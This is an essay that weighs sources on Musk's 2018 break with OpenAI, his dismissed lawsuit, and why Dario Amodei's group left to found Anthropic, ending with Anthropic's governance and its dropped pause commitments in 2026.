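By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to lead AI work at Tesla, suggested that the lab attach itself to Tesla and fund itself from Tesla's revenue. Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that Karpathy was "exactly right". Brockman preferred to expand OpenAI and, if possible, keep it a nonprofit. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, and in the same passage he called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". He probably meant both, since a reputation for caring about safety was useful to a lab that couldn't match Google's pay.

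Musk told the staff in February that he was leaving. According to the article, he said OpenAI had to move faster, and when a researcher called this reckless, Musk called the researcher a "jackass" and stormed out.

The researcher was Joshua Achiam, who had joined as an intern the previous autumn and is now OpenAI's chief futurist. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that he told the jury 50 or 60 people were at the meeting, and that Musk wanted to pursue AGI aggressively because he feared another company would get there first and misuse it. Achiam objected that a race would be unsafe. "He snapped and called me a jackass," Achiam testified. At the next staff meeting, his colleagues gave him a small trophy with a golden jackass and the inscription "Never stop being a jackass for safety", according to Piedmont Exedra.

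Musk denied having used the word against OpenAI's safety researchers. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* lists his answer among the moments when he seemed disingenuous. Achiam is not a neutral witness, because he works for the company that Musk was suing. But his account matches what three people told the Times years earlier, and his colleagues probably wouldn't have made a trophy about the argument if it hadn't happened. Brockman, also a defendant, gave similar testimony about the meeting. According to TechCentral.ie, he recalled that Musk planned to develop AI at Tesla without regard for safety, because Musk saw little use in the "sheep" dictating safety if the "wolves" did not.

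If Achiam and Brockman are right, Musk still thought AGI was dangerous but worried more about who would get it first, so his fear became a reason to build it faster. His reasoning reflects the race the article describes.

OpenAI lost its best-known donor when Musk left, and the article presents the Microsoft deal as the consequence. The two events are connected, but less directly than that. The founders had agreed months before he left that they needed a for-profit company. By March 2018 Altman was designing an investment with a limit on returns, and in December he told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years, even if it grew aggressively. But the lab wanted to compete with Google, and Musk himself said that this would take "billions per year immediately or forget it".

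OpenAI announced the new company in March 2019. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. Altman sent a draft of the announcement to Musk, who asked him to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the company. Microsoft invested $1 billion later that year, in the deal that Dario Amodei disliked.

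OpenAI had worked with Microsoft before. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million of computing for $10 million, on condition that OpenAI promote Microsoft's products. Musk said the terms made him feel "nauseous", and Microsoft dropped that condition. But in December 2018 Altman was arranging to move OpenAI's computing "from Google to Microsoft", so the lab he had proposed to keep Google from getting to AGI first had come to rely on computing it bought from Google.

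Musk's exit strongly influenced who funded OpenAI's move to becoming commercial, but it didn't cause that move. If he had won, OpenAI would probably have depended on him and Tesla.

### The verdict

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves unjustly, and that Microsoft had helped. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-member advisory jury in Oakland unanimously found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public (2026) reports. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026).

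The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, or whether the founders had misled Musk about the nonprofit. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jury also never reached the claim against Microsoft, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival. No one asked the jury to rule on whether an insult at a party had led to OpenAI. The verdict does suggest that Musk could have complained much earlier. Schrager reported for the *Daily Journal*, a legal newspaper, that OpenAI had argued his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019.

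Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. In a separate case, Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market. A jury in Fort Worth, Texas, is due to hear it in March 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

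## Why did Dario Amodei's group leave OpenAI and found Anthropic?

Anthropic came out of distrust of OpenAI, much as OpenAI had come out of distrust of Google. Metz and colleagues say that Dario Amodei disliked the commercial direction that came with the Microsoft deal, and that he and other researchers went to OpenAI's board to try to push Sam Altman out. When that failed, they say, about 15 people left to build AI "with very tight controls".

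Sally Aldous, an Anthropic spokeswoman, told the Times that Anthropic's co-founders had made no attempt to remove Altman. She said they had decided for themselves to start a company, told OpenAI's leaders, and negotiated an exit over several weeks. Her statement contradicts the claim that the group tried to get the board to remove Altman, and therefore the claim that it left because this failed. It does not contradict what the reporters write about Microsoft, how many people left or what they planned to build. It covers only Anthropic's co-founders, while the article's phrase "he and other researchers" could include people who never joined the company.

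### The Microsoft deal

The explanation about Microsoft was already circulating. In *Anthropic AI*, Matuschak quotes an early press report in which two people familiar with the split attributed it to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's $1 billion investment.

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said it was false that "we left because we didn't like the deal with Microsoft", according to the podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He also denied leaving over commercialisation, noting that his team had built GPT-3, the model OpenAI sold, and that he had helped sell it. But he acknowledged "a lot of questions about exactly how we do the deal".

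A report by the journalist Kevin Roose, published in The Atlantic on 29 September 2026, helps explain what those questions were. Roose interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and chat logs, according to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026). *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a longer Chinese summary by 龙, describes a dispute over OpenAI's charter, which committed the lab to stop competing with any safer AGI project that appeared and to help it instead. The most likely way to do that was to let the other project take over OpenAI, so Amodei wanted Microsoft to have no power to block a takeover. Altman told him that Microsoft would not agree. Amodei became convinced that Altman had given up the point to close the deal, or had never raised it, and had then lied to him.

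In the chapter *Gods and Demons* of her book *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao lists Altman's lack of transparency about the Microsoft deal among the things that alarmed Amodei. So the deal probably contributed to his departure, but mainly because it made him doubt Altman's honesty and OpenAI's commitment to a safety promise. The New York Times article presents this only as a complaint about commerce.

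Amodei's denial also deserves some skepticism. By 2024 Anthropic had taken billions from Amazon and Google, so it would have been awkward for him to say he left OpenAI over a technology company's money. According to Roose, the two sides had agreed not to disparage each other in public, which may be why Amodei gave Fridman such a general answer.

Amodei wanted OpenAI to be less commercial. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin's March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which To Vima republished, describes a memo he wrote in his last weeks there. In it, he contrasted "market companies", which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good companies", which do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market.

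### The alleged attempt to remove Altman

Hagey and Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies, and describe an incident that may be the source of the Times' claim about the board. Early in 2020, Altman called Amodei and his sister Daniela, who was also a manager at OpenAI, into a conference room. He accused them of plotting against him by encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another executive, so Daniela called in that executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

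A chief executive who believed this was happening might well have called it an attempt to oust him, and people he told could have repeated that to reporters in good faith. But encouraging negative feedback is a much weaker charge than asking for someone's dismissal, and even the weaker charge is disputed. The Amodeis also had an informal route to the board through Holden Karnofsky, a director and Daniela's husband, so complaints about Altman could have reached the directors without a formal approach.

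Amodei had a motive. According to Tech Brew, he wrote "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself" in private notes that the New Yorker obtained for an April 2026 investigation. This line is strong evidence of what he thought of Altman, but it doesn't show what he asked the board to do.

Neither Hagey and Jin nor 龙 mentions a request to the board to remove Altman. The headline of APPSO's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026) describes Amodei as trying to force Altman out, but APPSO was summarising a Times profile, so this isn't independent confirmation.

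Witnesses in the trial of Musk's lawsuit testified at length about Altman's honesty, mostly in connection with his brief removal in 2023. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that Ilya Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board that year accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy. Sutskever's memo makes Amodei's distrust harder to dismiss as a personal grudge, though it is not evidence of what happened in 2020. The timing of the Times article may also have affected its claim, because anyone who spoke to the reporters after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman could have reinterpreted the earlier quarrel because of it.

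The board probably heard complaints about Altman from people close to Amodei. But the claim that Amodei's group tried to get Altman removed still depends on the Times' five unnamed sources.

### Trust, safety and rivalry

Amodei's distrust of OpenAI's leaders began before the Microsoft deal. In late 2017, when Musk was withdrawing and the lab needed money, Greg Brockman and Sutskever discussed selling governments the rights to its future AGI, according to five people who spoke to Roose. They reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI from private companies, so OpenAI might as well be paid for it. That December, Amodei warned them by email that the plan could worsen an arms race and lead to human rights atrocities. Hagey and Jin report that Brockman had in mind the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, including Russia and China, and that Amodei considered quitting. OpenAI told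 The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

The email is some of the best evidence that Amodei cared about safety, because he wrote it three years before he left, when he had no company of his own to promote.

Hagey and Jin give at least as much space to personal disputes. In 2017 Musk asked for a list of what every employee had contributed, and OpenAI then fired between 10 and 20 per cent of its staff, which Amodei thought needlessly cruel. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He later learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire him if he did a bad job. When Brockman wanted to join the language-model project, Amodei refused, and Daniela, who co-led it, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. Amodei also felt he got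 too little credit. He was angry to discover that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without telling him. In November 2019 Altman promised him the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever.

By 2019 Amodei was thinking of moving to DeepMind. Jared Kaplan, a physics professor who worked with him on language models, suggested taking the safety-minded staff and starting a company instead. In 2020 Amodei gave Altman a list of conditions for staying, including a veto for the safety team over new products. According to Roose, Amodei expected Altman to refuse. Hagey and Jin report that Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. They say Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. The veto was a safety demand. The other demands may have been too, but they would also have given Amodei more power and kept a rival away from him.

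The talks over leaving, which the group called "the Divorce", fit Aldous's account of a negotiated exit. The group could take some internal research documents. It could also recruit OpenAI staff for a few weeks, after which neither side would poach from the other for a year. In December 2020 Amodei told an online staff meeting that he and six others were resigning. OpenAI then removed all seven from the call, closed their accounts and locked their laptops remotely. Including the people they recruited, the number who left was close to the article's figure of 15.

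Amodei has usually attributed the departure to beliefs his group shared. In July 2023, months before the article, he told an interviewer that the group believed models would keep improving with more computing power, and that they would also need work on safety. "We really trusted each other," he added, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). Business Today reports that he told Bloomberg more bluntly in June 2026 that he saw no point in arguing with people he didn't trust and whose vision he didn't share. Daniela Amodei told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the founders were "running towards something versus running away from something".

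| Source | How close it is to the events | Motives it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's email about selling AGI | Written in 2017 | Safety |
| Amodei's private notes | Written while he was at OpenAI | Distrust of Altman |
| The early press report | Two unnamed people, soon after the split | Commerce |
| Metz and colleagues | Unnamed people, three years later | Commerce, safety |
| Amodei's interviews | A participant, two to six years later | Safety, trust, different visions |
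| *Gods and Demons* | A journalist's book, more than four years later | Safety, trust |
| Hagey and Jin | Current and former staff, five years later | Rivalry, trust, safety |
| Roose | More than 150 people and internal documents, almost six years later | Trust, safety, commerce |

Safety and trust are hard to separate as reasons for leaving. If AGI could destroy humanity, it matters a great deal whether the person in charge of it tells the truth, and Hao writes that Amodei saw Altman's behaviour this way. Rivalry is a more distinct reason, and it probably explains some of the bitterness. Amodei didn't mention the fights with Brockman in his answers to Fortune and Fridman, but people rarely say they left a job because of wounded pride. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* notes that Hagey also found plenty of evidence for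 the safety explanation.

None of these motives fully explains why the group started a new lab. Amodei could have gone to DeepMind, which also had safety researchers, without adding another competitor. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in The Information, reports that he had long worried about Altman and OpenAI controlling the most powerful AI. This is the best support for the article's thesis in Anthropic's case, because as the head of a rival lab he could try to beat OpenAI, which he could have done little to stop as a safety researcher at DeepMind.

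### Did the group speed up the race?

The most serious objection to the group's account of itself concerns its work before leaving OpenAI. In a 26-page internal paper in 2017, Amodei argued that machine intelligence depended largely on scale and that bigger models would be smarter. His team then built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he, Kaplan and other future founders of Anthropic published the "scaling laws", which describe how a language model improves as its size, training data and computing power increase. These laws gave competitors a reason to build larger models and a way to predict the results.

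Hao reports elsewhere in her book that Amodei insisted on training GPT-3 with all 10,000 chips of a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver, while some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. His team's research had also helped secure Microsoft's investment, a deal he came to distrust. An enlarged GPT-2 won over a doubtful Bill Gates at a demonstration in April 2019.

The group replied that safety researchers need powerful models to study. Amodei's team had developed a technique in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. He told Hao in 2019 that this required a language model good enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. He also argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as it could but delay releasing the results, so that it could use its lead to make the models safe. Both arguments depended on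 the belief that someone else would soon build such models anyway.

The argument about research is the strongest of these. Training on human ratings became a standard way to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful, and nobody could have learned much about it from very small models. But this training also made chatbots much easier to sell. Hao points out that several of the projects behind OpenAI's commercial success began as safety research.

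The argument about using a lead is weaker, because OpenAI released GPT-3 to customers in the summer of 2020 and Google and DeepMind took notice. Amodei's account also makes the discovery seem less inevitable. He told Fridman that "some single digit number of people have driven forward the whole field" by realising what scale could do. If so few people saw it, their decision to act on it mattered more.

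Amodei's group probably brought the AI boom forward, but it didn't start the boom alone. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all supported building GPT-3, and Google had invented the type of neural network it used. According to Hao, other companies did not put huge sums into scaling until after ChatGPT, which OpenAI released almost two years after the group left. Nobody can say with much confidence how many months or years earlier the boom came because of the group.

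Anthropic then became another competitor. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. According to 龙, some OpenAI employees call the Amodeis hypocrites for warning about AI while speeding up the race. Daniela Amodei has wondered aloud whether Anthropic might accidentally be making things worse.

Amodei's main defence is what he calls a "race to the top". He told Fridman that arguing with a boss achieves little, while a successful company with better practices can make its competitors copy them. In that case, he said, it wouldn't matter which company won.

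### Anthropic's "very tight controls"

The phrase "very tight controls" is the reporters' description of the plan. Anthropic's announcement in May 2021, which Matuschak quotes, described a goal of building "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and deploying them in a way that benefits people, so the company was never simply a research institute. But in 2021 Amodei imagined a much smaller company, a safety lab of about 50 people, and thought building AGI would cost about $10 billion. Few investors could supply that much, so the lab was always likely to need a very large company behind it.

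The article reports that Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic and Google $2 billion. The total was six times what Microsoft had put into OpenAI in 2019. Amodei might answer that he objected to the terms of the Microsoft deal, as he told Fridman, but the money exposed Anthropic to the same commercial pressure.

Anthropic's main formal protection is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's shares. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes the trust's role as set out in the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. The trust elects a majority of the board, which gives it far more power than DeepMind's ethics board had. On almost everything else, a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of the vote. The trust's power has no end date, though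 it can be amended. This should protect Anthropic from impatient shareholders, but it also makes the company's safety depend heavily on the judgement of its founders, who say they left OpenAI because they could not trust the people in charge.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause whether or not its competitors did. Those commitments were about as close as a company could come to the "very tight controls" in the New York Times article. On 18 November 2026 the signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that they accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cite the February decision. The signatories don't all share the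 same idea of safety. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, along with people who want AI to develop faster.

The February decision is a problem for Amodei's "race to the top". He had predicted that competitors would copy Anthropic's good practices, but the decision moved Anthropic closer to companies that had never promised to pause.
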